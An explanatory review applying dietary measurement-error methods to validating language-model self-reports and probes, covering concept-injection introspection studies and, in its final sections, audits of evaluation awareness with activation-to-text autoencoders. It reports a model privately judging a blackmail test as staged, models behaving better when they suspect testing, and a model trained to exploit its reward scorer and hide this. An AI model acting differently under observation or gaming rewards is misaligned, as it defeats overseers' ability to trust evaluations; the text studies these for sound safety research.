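In *Structure of dietary measurement error*, Kipnis, Subar and colleagues (2003) calculated that if a difference in energy or protein intake doubled the risk of a disease, the questionnaire would show a relative risk of 1.1 at most, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.14 or less. For protein relative to total energy, the same doubling would appear as about 1.3, a λ of 0.38. Adjusting for energy helps because a person who underreports every food by a third still reports the right proportions.

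Self-ratings might benefit from a similar adjustment. Models that rate themselves as happy also tend to rate themselves as interested and focused, so a researcher could subtract a model's average rating across several moods from its rating of each one. This would remove the effect of a general tendency to give high ratings, if it affects all the ratings equally. It would also remove the effect of any real state that raises all of them.

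### Two self-reports with the same bias

Researchers without biomarkers had checked questionnaires against recalls or food diaries, assuming that the errors in the two were unrelated. Kipnis and colleagues found that people who under-report on one instrument tend to under-report on the other, so this assumption fails. With recalls as the reference, researchers would have underestimated the attenuation, by up to 60% for energy-adjusted protein. Ravelli and Schoeller (2020), in *Traditional Self-Reported Dietary Instruments Are Prone to Inaccuracies*, also report that recalls, diaries and questionnaires agree strongly with one another, yet biomarkers show systematic misreporting in all three.

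Kaaks and colleagues show the effect on correlations using pilot data from a European study of diet and cancer. They first estimated how well a questionnaire measured protein intake by assuming that its errors were unrelated to those of 12 recalls. They then added urinary nitrogen and allowed the two sets of errors to be related.

| Group | Participants | Correlation with true intake, without biomarker | With biomarker |
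|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch men | 68 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Italian men | 59 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Italian women | 158 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Dutch women | 68 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The estimate fell in three of the four groups, but with so few people, chance could explain much of the difference between the groups.

The size of the distortion depends on how good the two instruments are. If their correlations with the truth are ρ₁ and ρ₂ and their errors have a correlation of *e*, shared error multiplies the correlation between them by

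1 + *e* × √[(1/ρ₁² − 1)(1/ρ₂² − 1)]

Kaaks and colleagues give this expression for the bias in λ, and it applies equally to the correlation. With *e* at 0.2, if two instruments each correlate at 0.5 with the truth, the correlation between them will be 1.6 times as high as it should be. If each correlates with the truth at only 0.3, the correlation between them will be 3 times as high as it should be. A mood rating and a probe of that quality should have a correlation of 0.09, but modest shared error would raise it to 0.27. Shared error inflates the correlation most when the measures are weak, because most of their variation is error.

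### The method of triads

The attenuation formula for mood ratings left one equation with two unknowns. A third measure, M, supplies two more equations and adds only one unknown. If each measure is a multiple of the latent state plus an error, and the three errors are unrelated, the correlation between any two measures is the product of their correlations with the state:

- r(T, R) = ρ(T)·ρ(R)
- r(T, M) = ρ(T)·ρ(M)
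- r(R, M) = ρ(R)·ρ(M)

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only the self-report's introspective accuracy:

**ρ(T) = √[r(T, R)·r(T, M) / r(R, M)]**

Nutrition researchers call this the method of triads and usually apply it to a questionnaire, a set of dietary recalls and a biomarker. It is the counterpart, for continuous measurements, of the latent class model with three tests.

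Suppose that a self-report has a correlation of 0.5 with a probe and 0.3 with a third measure, and that the probe and the third measure have a correlation of 0.4. The formula gives √(0.5 × 0.3 / 0.4), or 0.61. But if the self-report and the probe would have had a correlation of only 0.3 without shared error, the true answer is √(0.3 × 0.3 / 0.4), or 0.47. An error correlation of 0.29 between the two is enough to cause this. It changes the verdict on all three measures:

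| Measure | Estimated correlation with the state | True correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Probe | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Third measure | 0.49 | 0.63 |

The third measure is as good as the probe, but it looks much worse because the other two measures share errors that it doesn't. With 1,000 independent conversations, the standard error of the self-report's estimate would be about 0.03, which is small compared with the bias of 0.14.

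Gormley, Bai and Brennan (2019), in *Combining biomarker and self-reported dietary intake data*, measured this bias in simulated studies of 1,000 people. For a questionnaire whose true correlation with intake was 0.58, the average estimate was also 0.58 when the questionnaire's errors were unrelated to those in the recalls. The estimate rose to 0.63, 0.71 and 0.79 when the correlation between the errors was 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. For a questionnaire with a true correlation of 0.37, the estimate was 0.62 when the error correlation was 0.5.

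*Assessment of vegetable, fruit, and antioxidant vitamin intake in cancer epidemiology* (Ocké, 1996) recommends reporting a range, since questionnaires and recalls probably share errors. The upper limit is the triads estimate. The lower limit is the questionnaire's correlation with the biomarker, because biomarker errors that are unrelated to the questionnaire's errors can only weaken that correlation. In the invented example, the range is 0.30 to 0.61, which contains the true value. *Relative Validity and Reproducibility of a Semi-quantitative Food Frequency Questionnaire*, a study of an Iranian cohort, reports such ranges, including 0.41 to 0.71 for protein and 0.12 to 0.46 for sodium. Gormley and colleagues warn that researchers who treat the upper limit as a plausible value may still be far too confident in their questionnaire.

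The formula can also give impossible results. In Ocké's data on vitamin C, the estimated correlation between the recalls and true intake was 1.01. It would have been 0.97 if one of the three observed correlations had been 0.14 instead of 0.13. For cholesterol, one correlation was negative, so the formula required the square root of a negative number. Such results can come from chance or from shared errors. Even the estimate for protein, a possible 0.63, had a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.82, because the study had only 61 participants. *Applying the triads method in the validation of dietary intake using biomarkers* (Yokota, Miyazaki and Ito, 2010) reviewed 16 studies with between 27 and 161 participants. One of them estimated a questionnaire's correlation with true vitamin B12 intake at 1.66.

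Researchers who study language models can run far more conversations than that, but the correlations may be much weaker. If all three were 0.10, the estimate would be 0.32, with a standard error of about 0.08 even with 1,000 independent conversations.

### Whether a probe resembles a biomarker

Kaaks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of biomarker. Recovery markers, such as doubly labelled water and urinary nitrogen, rely on a known balance between what enters the body and what leaves it. The proportion recovered is about the same for everyone, so researchers can convert the reading into grams of protein or units of energy. Concentration markers, such as beta-carotene in the blood, only correlate with intake. Beta-carotene levels also depend on whether people smoke, how they cook their vegetables and how much fat they eat with them. These influences differ between people and persist over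 time, so a second blood sample tends to repeat the error of the first.

A probe is closer to a concentration marker. Its score has no natural unit, and topic and style affect it as persistently as smoking affects beta-carotene levels. According to Kaaks and colleagues, if questionnaires and recalls share errors, a concentration marker can add at most an upper limit on the questionnaire's accuracy. Yokota and colleagues found that most applications of the triads method nevertheless used concentration markers.

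Even this comparison makes probes look better validated than they are. Nutrition researchers know how beta-carotene gets from a carrot into the blood, and which steps vary between people. They can also run feeding studies, where they know the true intake because they supply measured amounts of food. The nearest equivalent for a probe is to impose a state on the model by intervening on its activations, but researchers can be less sure what state they have imposed than what a weighed meal contained.

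The greatest advantage of biomarkers is that their errors come from different sources than the errors in self-reports. Someone who forgets eating a sandwich, or is embarrassed to mention it, still excretes the nitrogen. A probe's errors are not separated in this way from errors in the model's answer.

Recovery markers have limits too. Doubly labelled water measures energy burned, so a person who is losing weight will seem to under-report even if their answers are accurate. Very few recovery markers exist, but Kaaks and colleagues point out that having one makes the elaborate statistics unnecessary. The marker's errors are unrelated from one occasion to the next, so researchers can compare the questionnaire directly with two readings of the marker and do without the dietary recalls. Two readings of a probe could replace a third measure in the same way only if nothing except the latent state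 carried over between them.

### Running the same conversation again

Researchers who study models have an advantage over those who study diets because they can copy a conversation and ask a new question from exactly the same starting point. In OPEN, participants under-reported more the second time, which *Dietary assessment methods in epidemiological research* attributes to their waning commitment to a time-consuming task. A fresh copy of a model has no record of the earlier question, so repeated questioning can't cause the same decline.

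Repeating the question would achieve little. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on psychological research with language models, restates the rule that reliability limits validity. If a questionnaire's scores on two occasions correlate at 0.40, its correlation with even a perfectly measured criterion can't exceed √0.40, or about 0.63. A model that always picks its most likely answer gives the same rating every time it starts from the same conversation. This perfect repeatability removes the limit but doesn't show that the rating is accurate.

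Changing the question between copies would be more useful. One copy could rate how happy it is and another how unhappy. A model that tends to give high numbers would score highly on both, and subtracting one rating from the other would cancel much of that tendency. Researchers could also vary the scale, the language or the order of the options, and measure how much of the variation in ratings comes from these changes. But a bias that affects every version of the question, such as one from training the model to describe itself as content, would remain, just as person-specific bias remains after dietary recalls are averaged.

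### Third measures for a language model

The method of triads needs a third measure that responds to the same state but has errors unrelated to those of the self-report and the probe. Each candidate has its own likely sources of shared error.

| Third measure | Errors it may share with the self-report | Errors it may share with the probe |
|---|---|---|
| A reworded self-report | Learned habits of self-description | Effects of the question on the activations |
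| A second probe | Disturbances in the activations | Training texts and their labels |
| Another model's judgement of the conversation | Topic and tone of the text | Topic and tone of the text |
| The model's choices | Instructions, persona and training in how to behave | Features of the prompt that influence the choice |

Checking a model's self-report against a reworded self-report has the same weakness as checking a diet questionnaire against a dietary recall, because both reports come from the same source. Another model's judgement does not use the first model's activations, but it depends entirely on the text. Tools that translate activations into text use the same activations as the probe.

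The model's choices seem the most promising check. To test a model's rating of its interest in a task, researchers could let it either continue or switch to another task, and record how often it continues. They would need to offer the choice in a copy of the conversation without the rating question, or the model might choose whatever fits the rating it had just given. They would also need to vary the persona separately from the state, since an instruction to be enthusiastic could raise the rating, the probe score and the willingness to continue.

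Choices may have little to do with self-reports. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a gap between self-reports and behavior, and *Don't Ask* cites earlier work that found one too. A gap doesn't show which measure is wrong, because a choice also depends on things other than the state, such as how difficult the alternative looks.

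A third measure of this kind can still expose shared error. Suppose a self-report correlates 0.30 with a probe and 0.03 with the model's choices, while the probe correlates 0.20 with those choices. The formula then gives an accuracy of 0.21 for the self-report and an impossible 1.41 for the probe. If the sample is large enough to rule out chance, at least one assumption has failed. The self-report and the probe may agree for some reason other than the state, or the prompt may be affecting both the choices and the probe.

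## Reports of changes that experimenters made inside the model

When experimenters change a language model's activations themselves, they know which prompts they applied the change to. They can therefore count the errors in the model's self-reports or a probe's readings, instead of inferring them from how often the two agree.

### Concept injection

The best-known method is concept injection, which Lindsey used in October 2025 to test Anthropic's Claude models. It works as follows:

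1. The experimenter sends the model the request "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "dust", and records the activations at one layer just before the reply.
2. Subtracting the average activations for many other words leaves a vector, a list of numbers that represents the concept.
3. A new prompt explains that a researcher can inject thoughts into the model's network. It asks whether the model detects one and what the thought is about.
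4. While the model reads the question and answers it, the experimenter adds a multiple of the vector to the activations at the same layer. In control trials, the experimenter adds nothing.
5. Another Claude model grades the reply. To succeed, the reply must be coherent, claim a detection, name the right concept, and make the claim before it mentions the word.

The last requirement keeps the model from inferring the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 control trials, the production models never claimed to detect an injection.

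A trial counts as a success only if the model identifies the right concept, but any claim of detection in a control trial counts as a false alarm. The sensitivity of the bare yes-or-no answer is therefore at least 20% at that setting, though Lindsey picked the setting because it gave the best results.

Zero false alarms in 100 trials doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *f*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when

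*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

The 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate is thus about 3%, which matters a great deal if the state is rare. If the state is present on 1% of 10,000 prompts and the model reports it on 20% of those, 20 reports would be correct. A false alarm rate of 3% would add 297 wrong ones, so only 6% of the reports would be true. After 1,000 control trials without a false alarm, the limit would be 0.3%, and at least 40% of the reports would be true.

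The error rates also depend on the question and on how the model was trained. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. Only two of the 50 replies under injection suggested any awareness of the injected concept. Some versions of Claude trained to avoid refusals often gave false alarms, and in models that had only been pretrained, false alarms were at least as common as successes.

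### Sham runs and matched disturbances

A much larger test had a negative result. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports over 78,000 measurements on eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Each test starts with a question from an existing benchmark, such as an arithmetic problem. The model processes the question once normally and once while the software alters a component, usually the activations at layer 16. The model then states whether its computation changed and how confident it is.

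Ferrara compares the model's answers with three controls. In sham runs, the model gets the same questions but nothing is altered, so a model that always reports a change gains no credit. Random disturbances show whether the model responds to the specific alteration or to any damage. In the third control, an unaltered copy of the model receives only the visible text, which shows how much an outside reader could infer.

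Earlier studies had used random vectors of the same length as the real one. Ferrara argues that these usually disrupt the model less than the real one does, and tried instead to match the effect on the model's output. The match was close for Qwen2.5 7B, but for Mistral 7B the random vectors had about 40% more effect than the real one. The other six models received random vectors of a standard length.

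The main measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher score than a sham run, with ties counting as half. For yes-or-no answers it is a simple function of Youden's index:

AUROC = (1 + *J*) / 2

Chance is 0.5 both on this scale and for accuracy, which Ferrara uses for the probes.

| Measure | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no report | Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B together | AUROC of about 0.5007 |
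| Linear probe at the altered layer | Qwen2.5 7B | accuracy of 95.8% |
| Linear probe at the altered layer | Mistral 7B | accuracy of 75.0% |
| Yes-or-no report after training | Qwen2.5 7B | AUROC near 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | Qwen2.5 7B | AUROC of 0.647 |

An AUROC of 0.5007 means that the two models claimed a change only 0.14 percentage points more often in altered runs than in sham runs. Ferrara also ran an equivalence test to limit how large the effect could be, and it put the AUROC below 0.5015. These results come from 11,216 pairs of runs on the two models. The comparison across all eight models has only 508 pairs, between 10 and 94 per model. The average AUROC there is also about chance, but the comparison could miss a modest ability in any one model.

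The average combines two opposite response patterns. In the smaller comparison, Qwen2.5 7B reported no change in any run that produced a readable answer, while Mistral 7B reported a change in 95% of altered runs and 90% of sham runs. Without the sham runs, Mistral would have appeared to detect 95% of the changes.

Unreadable answers were more common in altered runs, which complicates the estimate. Ferrara dropped any pair that contained one. Counting them as denials instead would turn the tiny advantage into a small disadvantage. Neither way of counting gives any sign of a useful ability.

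The alteration left a trace that the probes could detect. Their accuracies correspond to 46 and 36 correct answers out of 48, so the second in particular is imprecise. Probes at later layers, closer to where the answer forms, made no errors on 48 test samples, though their true error rate could be as high as 6%. Ferrara concludes that the information is present but doesn't reach the verbal report.

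To check that the procedure could detect a real ability, Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen2.5 7B to report alterations along 400 random directions. The copy then answered correctly on all 100 runs altered along new directions and all 100 sham runs. Such training may create a narrow detector instead of revealing an ability the model already had. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, trained a small model to detect injected concepts with 100% accuracy. Training on detection alone gave limited help with identifying the concepts, and training on both tasks gave limited help with controlling them.

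Qwen's answer never varied, but its stated confidence averaged 0.86 in sham runs and 0.62 in altered ones. A researcher could therefore use low confidence as the self-report instead of the word "yes". But the drop may not be a self-report at all, since a disturbance that made the model less sure of every answer would have the same effect.

### Locating an injection

Rubin and colleagues got far better results with a different question. They gave OLMo 3 32B, an open model, nine numbered sentences and added a vector to the activations on one of them. They then asked the model which sentence they had altered, and took the digit from 1 to 9 that it scored highest as its response. On the same trials, a linear probe predicted the answer from the model's activations. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

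| Layer of the injection | Model's answer correct | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 37.7% | 83.1% |
| 0 | 89.6% | 99.1% |

The model, the question and the relative strength of the injection were the same in both rows. A researcher who tried only layer 6 would have concluded that the model reports its internal changes poorly. Ferrara's main experiments used one layer, and a smaller set on three models covered layers 8 to 31, so they missed the early layers where OLMo did best. The form of the question may matter as much as the layer. A model that has to choose among nine sentences can't just answer "no". When Ferrara asked models to name the altered layer, they declined in about four trials out of five.

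High accuracy at this task may not require much introspection, however. Rubin's team found that a probe could locate the injection 37.2% of the time before OLMo had any training. In other networks with random weights, a trace of a stronger injection was still readable 256 tokens after the last sentence. The standard language model design carries such traces forward even without training, so the trained model only has to learn to read them. Nobody knows whether moods or beliefs leave traces that are as easy to read.

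*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* adds a "none" option to a similar task with ten positions, which makes false alarms measurable. With the digits 0 to 9 in order as labels, Llama 3.1 8B located 72% of injections and correctly answered "none" on 70% of clean prompts. When the researchers shuffled the digits, these figures fell to 36% and 13%. There were only 30 clean prompts per condition, but a drop from 21 correct answers to 4 is too large to be due to chance. The injected state was the same in both conditions, so the error rates depend on the question as well as the model.

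### What a correct answer might reflect

An injection could make a model say yes without making it aware of the change. Hahami and colleagues raised this objection in 2025 and, according to Rubin's team, found that injections can bias models towards affirmative answers. Lindsey had tested for such a bias by injecting concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was clearly no, and Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often with the injections.

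In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tried questions closer to the original. They injected 821 concepts into two very large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where the two questions gave different results, at one injection strength it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. At such layers, Qwen always said yes more often to the question about its own injected thoughts than to these other questions, so the bias toward yes explains only part of the result at those layers.

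Trials with no injection can't reveal this kind of error. Neither model raised a false alarm in those trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). The false claims appeared only when an injection was present and the correct answer was still no. To estimate specificity for a question about fear, researchers would therefore need trials that inject something other than fear, as well as trials with no injection.

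Lederman and Mahowald also argue that models detect an injection without detecting its content. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses about the concept, 75% were "apple". If the model had partial access to the content, its mistakes should have been related to the injected word. In a second experiment, they replaced the model's acknowledgement of the instructions with the word they were about to inject. Correct identification rose from 6% to 24% at the layer where this helped most, while detection rose by at most 11 points at any layer. Identification also dropped sharply when the injection stopped before the model began its reply. This suggests that the model often names the concept correctly because the injection makes it likely to mention that concept anyway.

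If they are right, the latent state behind a "yes" represents that something unusual has happened. Singh and colleagues tested how general that state is by imitating an injection with a prompt, leaving the model's activations alone. The prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had shown Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms, often classified these prompts as injections too. Neither model could reliably distinguish the prompts from injections even when the researchers added "a manipulation of the text" as a possible answer. Llama still mostly chose injection, and Qwen mostly chose no intervention.

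Singh's team conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They point out that even a simple rule could reliably detect injections by printing a message whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* rejects the contrast between detecting anomalies and introspecting, arguing that a report of an anomaly can count as introspection if it meets Lindsey's criteria. In its experiments, neither putting the concept's name at a position in the text without an injection nor injecting a random vector of equal size there led models to choose that position.

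This dispute is partly about what "introspection" means, but it also matters in practice, because a self-report that indicates only "something is odd" could have excellent sensitivity and specificity for injections and still be useless for checking a probe for sadness.

Other work suggests that models detect more than they report. Pearson-Vogel, Vaněk and colleagues (*Latent Introspection*, 2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied the injection, but its middle layers contained a clear signal of it that faded towards the final layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work in AI raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. According to the team's online summary (vgel, Vaněk and colleagues), the injection shifts the model slightly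 towards "yes" even when it almost always answers "no" to a naive question.

The better prompt also helped the model identify which of nine concepts was present. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61, out of a possible 3.17. This seems to conflict with the claim that detection is independent of content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the experiment doesn't separate recognising a concept from merely being more likely to mention it. Their data support the rest of the finding. In trials where their models answered no, the odds of a "yes" computed from the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection.

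Studies of the mechanism offer an explanation. According to *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Macar and colleagues (2026) found that some early features carry evidence of an injection and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise produce the default answer "no". *A mechanistic study* found a similar division among attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A group of 32 heads, about 3% to 4% of the total, influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two later heads helped select the position. Resetting the first group to its normal values could suppress reports even when the later heads still supplied the position.

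A self-report therefore seems to have something like a probe's threshold, which the prompt or further training can move. That would explain how Ferrara's probes could succeed where the reports failed. It also means low sensitivity under one prompt doesn't establish that the model lacks the information.

Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of this research in December and repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. The strongest candidates for real introspection are company models that outsiders can't examine in this way. For example, Singh's team could not run their imitation test on the Claude models that produced Lindsey's 20% figure. Shiller argues that researchers with access to company models now have to show that those models differ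 from the open ones.

### Error covariance and the hidden-label test

By imposing states on a model, researchers could measure how far its self-reports and a probe share errors, which ordinary prompts leave open. In the invented counts below, they inject a state into the model on 600 of 2,000 prompts, chosen at random. The error rates are the same as in the earlier example with shared errors.

| Self-report (T) | Probe (R) | Injected | Not injected | All prompts |
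|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 342 | 63 | 405 |
| yes | no | 18 | 77 | 95 |
| no | yes | 168 | 147 | 315 |
| no | no | 72 | 1,113 | 1,185 |
| Total | | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |

Because the researchers know the labels, they can count the shared errors. Both measures miss 72 of the 600 injections, or 12%, while the product of their separate miss rates is 6%. The error covariance is therefore 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.008. The same calculation for the other prompts gives 0.03.

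The same data can test a latent class model. The researchers hide the two middle columns, give an analyst only the column for all prompts, and compare the analyst's estimates with the known values. For Hui and Walter's method they also need a second set with a different prevalence, which they can create by injecting the state into 70% of the prompts. With the labels hidden, the method gives these estimates:

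| Quantity | Known value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share injected, set 1 | 30% | 30% |
| Share injected, set 2 | 70% | 63% |
| Self-report's sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Self-report's specificity | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Probe's sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Probe's specificity | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The method overrates both measures. Because the researchers chose the injected prompts at random, each measure has the same error rates in both sets, as Hui and Walter's method assumes. Apart from chance, only the shared errors can have caused the discrepancy. The analyst could try models with different kinds of shared error and see which comes closest to the known values. This comparison isn't possible on ordinary prompts, where several models may fit equally well.

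None of the injection studies described here ran this test. Rubin's team came closest, since their model and probe answered on the same trials, but their exported results contain only overall accuracies. At layer 6, the model was wrong on 62.3% of trials and the probe on 16.9%. Both could have been wrong together on between 0% and 16.9% of trials, compared with 10.5% if their errors were independent. The error covariance could therefore be between −0.11 and 0.06. A two-by-two table of the model's and probe's right and wrong answers would determine it.

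Ferrara's yes-or-no reports would not suit latent class methods, which fail when one measure is at chance. Qwen always gave the same answer, so its errors could not covary with anything. Its confidence rating, split into two categories at some threshold, would be a better candidate.

The choice of probe also matters. A probe trained to recognise injections may make almost no mistakes, as Ferrara's did at later layers, which leaves few or no errors it could share with the model's self-reports. To learn about a fear probe in ordinary use, researchers would have to test the version trained on frightening and calm texts, and inject fear without adding the probe's own direction.

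### From injected states to natural ones

These experiments measured error rates for injected states. Lindsey acknowledges that injection creates a situation unlike any in a model's training or use, and that it is unclear how the results carry over to natural conditions.

The mood probes had a similar problem, spectrum bias, because researchers had checked them on extreme moods. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein drew attention to this problem in medicine in 1978. One of their examples was a blood test for a protein that colon tumours produce. The test had looked excellent in patients with advanced cancer but later missed many early cases, which screening is meant to find.

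A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a measure's scores have the same normal spread with and without the state, and that its threshold gives a false alarm on 1% of prompts without it. The share of states it detects then depends on how far the state moves the score:

| Shift in the score, in standard deviations | Share of states detected |
|---|---|
| 4 | 95% |
| 3 | 75% |
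| 2 | 37% |
| 1 | 9% |

Injections are often strong. Rubin's main results used vectors four times as long as the activations they were added to. Early in OLMo's training, the probe located 98% of those injections but only 77% of injections a quarter as strong. Lindsey found that models usually missed weak injections, while very strong injections produced garbled text or replies that dwelt on the concept without recognising it as injected. The successes came at intermediate strengths, and nobody has established where natural states would fall on that scale.

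Variation in the strength of states can also cause shared errors. Suppose that half of all natural states are strong and half are weak, and that a self-report and a probe each detect 95% of the strong ones and 25% of the weak ones, for an overall sensitivity of 60% each. Even if their errors are independent at each strength, both will miss the same 28% of states, compared with the 16% expected from their overall rates, because both tend to miss weak states. An experiment that injects every state at one strength removes this source of shared error. A latent class model could then pass the hidden-label test but fail on natural states, so the test should use a mixture of strengths, including weak ones.

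Specificity also depends on which cases are tested. A test that correctly clears healthy volunteers may give false positives in people with a different disease that has similar symptoms. The clean trials in injection experiments resemble the healthy volunteers, and Singh's prompts about an obsession resemble the patients with the other disease. A specificity close to 100% on clean trials is therefore weak evidence that false positives will be rare in conversations that are strange for reasons other than an injection.

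In medicine, testing severe cases usually makes a test look too good, but testing language models with injected patterns could bias the result either way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that only a privileged set of a model's internal representations is available for report, while much more of its processing is automatic. A model that describes its natural states well might therefore fail to report an injected pattern outside that set. A model could also be good at reporting injected words such as "dust", which are easy to put into language, and have no access to whatever internal condition a mood rating is supposed to describe.

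## Signs that a model thinks it is being tested

Safety audits rely on a model behaving in tests as it would in real use. A model that believes it is being tested may behave better than usual, so auditors want to know when it holds that belief. Experimenters do not induce the belief, so nobody has labels showing when it is present.

Researchers know when they are testing a model, but the model may not suspect a test, or may suspect one during real work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and found that probes could distinguish tests from other text in all of them, with a best AUROC above 0.7. That score measures how well the probes detect tests, which could differ greatly from how well they detect the model's suspicion. Suppose that a model suspects a test in 30% of tests and in 2% of real conversations. A tool that detected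 this suspicion perfectly would separate tests from real conversations with an AUROC of only 0.64, so a probe that scored 0.95 on the same task would have to be responding to something other than the suspicion.

Auditors have four ways to check whether a model thinks it is being tested. They can read what it writes unprompted, ask it afterwards, apply a probe, or use a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into text. Unprompted statements may be becoming less useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

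### Turning activations into text

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build a natural language autoencoder (NLA) from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations at a single token and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the activations from that description alone.

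At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received activations of this kind as input. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on summaries of short texts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries after being told to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" where each text ends. In the main stage, reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of them. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from moving far from its initial style. The researchers measure progress by the share of variance explained:

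share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

The summaries alone typically bring this share to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

The training objective doesn't require descriptions to be true. The verbaliser also learned to describe a model's thoughts from another model's guesses about them, and Fraser-Taliente's team accept that this introduces unknown biases. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that developers validate released NLAs with the same reconstruction measure they use to train them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead checks separately whether each claim in a description is true of the activations and grounded in them.

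Fraser-Taliente's team found little sign that the two copies had developed a private code, though they could in principle. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. Another objection is that the verbaliser may just guess the nearby text and rewrite it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Three versions of the same base model, each with a different secret word, processed identical text, and the verbaliser gave a different answer for each, which it could not have done by rewriting the text.

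### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Anthropic has a test of whether a model will resort to blackmail, in which the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but the NLA's description of its activations included the line "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

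To measure this, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and ran the NLA on each. Another model graded the 50 descriptions, and one reference to a test was enough to flag the transcript. More than 5% of transcripts were flagged in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never voiced the belief. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports flagging rates of 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai.

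Since the belief has no labels, Fraser-Taliente's team checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction when they changed how likely the model was to suspect a test:

- They compared tests with real use. Besides the Claude.ai conversations, they examined 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding tool, and the NLA flagged two.
- They steered the model towards or away from a representation of being in a test. In all six evaluations they tried, the flagged share rose or fell as expected.
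- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The flagged share fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The first and third comparisons change the text, so an NLA that only recognised the style of a test would have produced much the same results. Steering is stronger evidence because it leaves the prompt unchanged. But the researchers obtained the steering direction from a prompt stating that the model was being tested, so the NLA may have been detecting the topic of testing rather than the model's belief that it was being tested.

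The grading rule makes this problem worse because it counted descriptions such as "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness. GPQA is a well-known science benchmark, but a model can recognise a question as typical of a benchmark without believing it is being tested. Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the subject matter alone may have triggered the flag.

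A small experiment on rewards gives better evidence that NLA descriptions capture something the model uses. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the NLA's description so that even numbers were penalised, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it in the public version.

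The NLA also helped in a case where the answer was known, because researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that scored its responses and to hide this. An automated auditor with an NLA identified this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for an auditor with other tools. Success depended on which layer of the model the NLA read. One trained on a later layer never mentioned the scoring system, though it often mentioned the model's individual biases.

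### False details and missed beliefs

NLA descriptions often contain false details. For a couplet about a man and a carrot, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente's team found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. These results all concern claims about the text, which anyone can check, and the researchers have no comparable error rate for claims about what the model believes.

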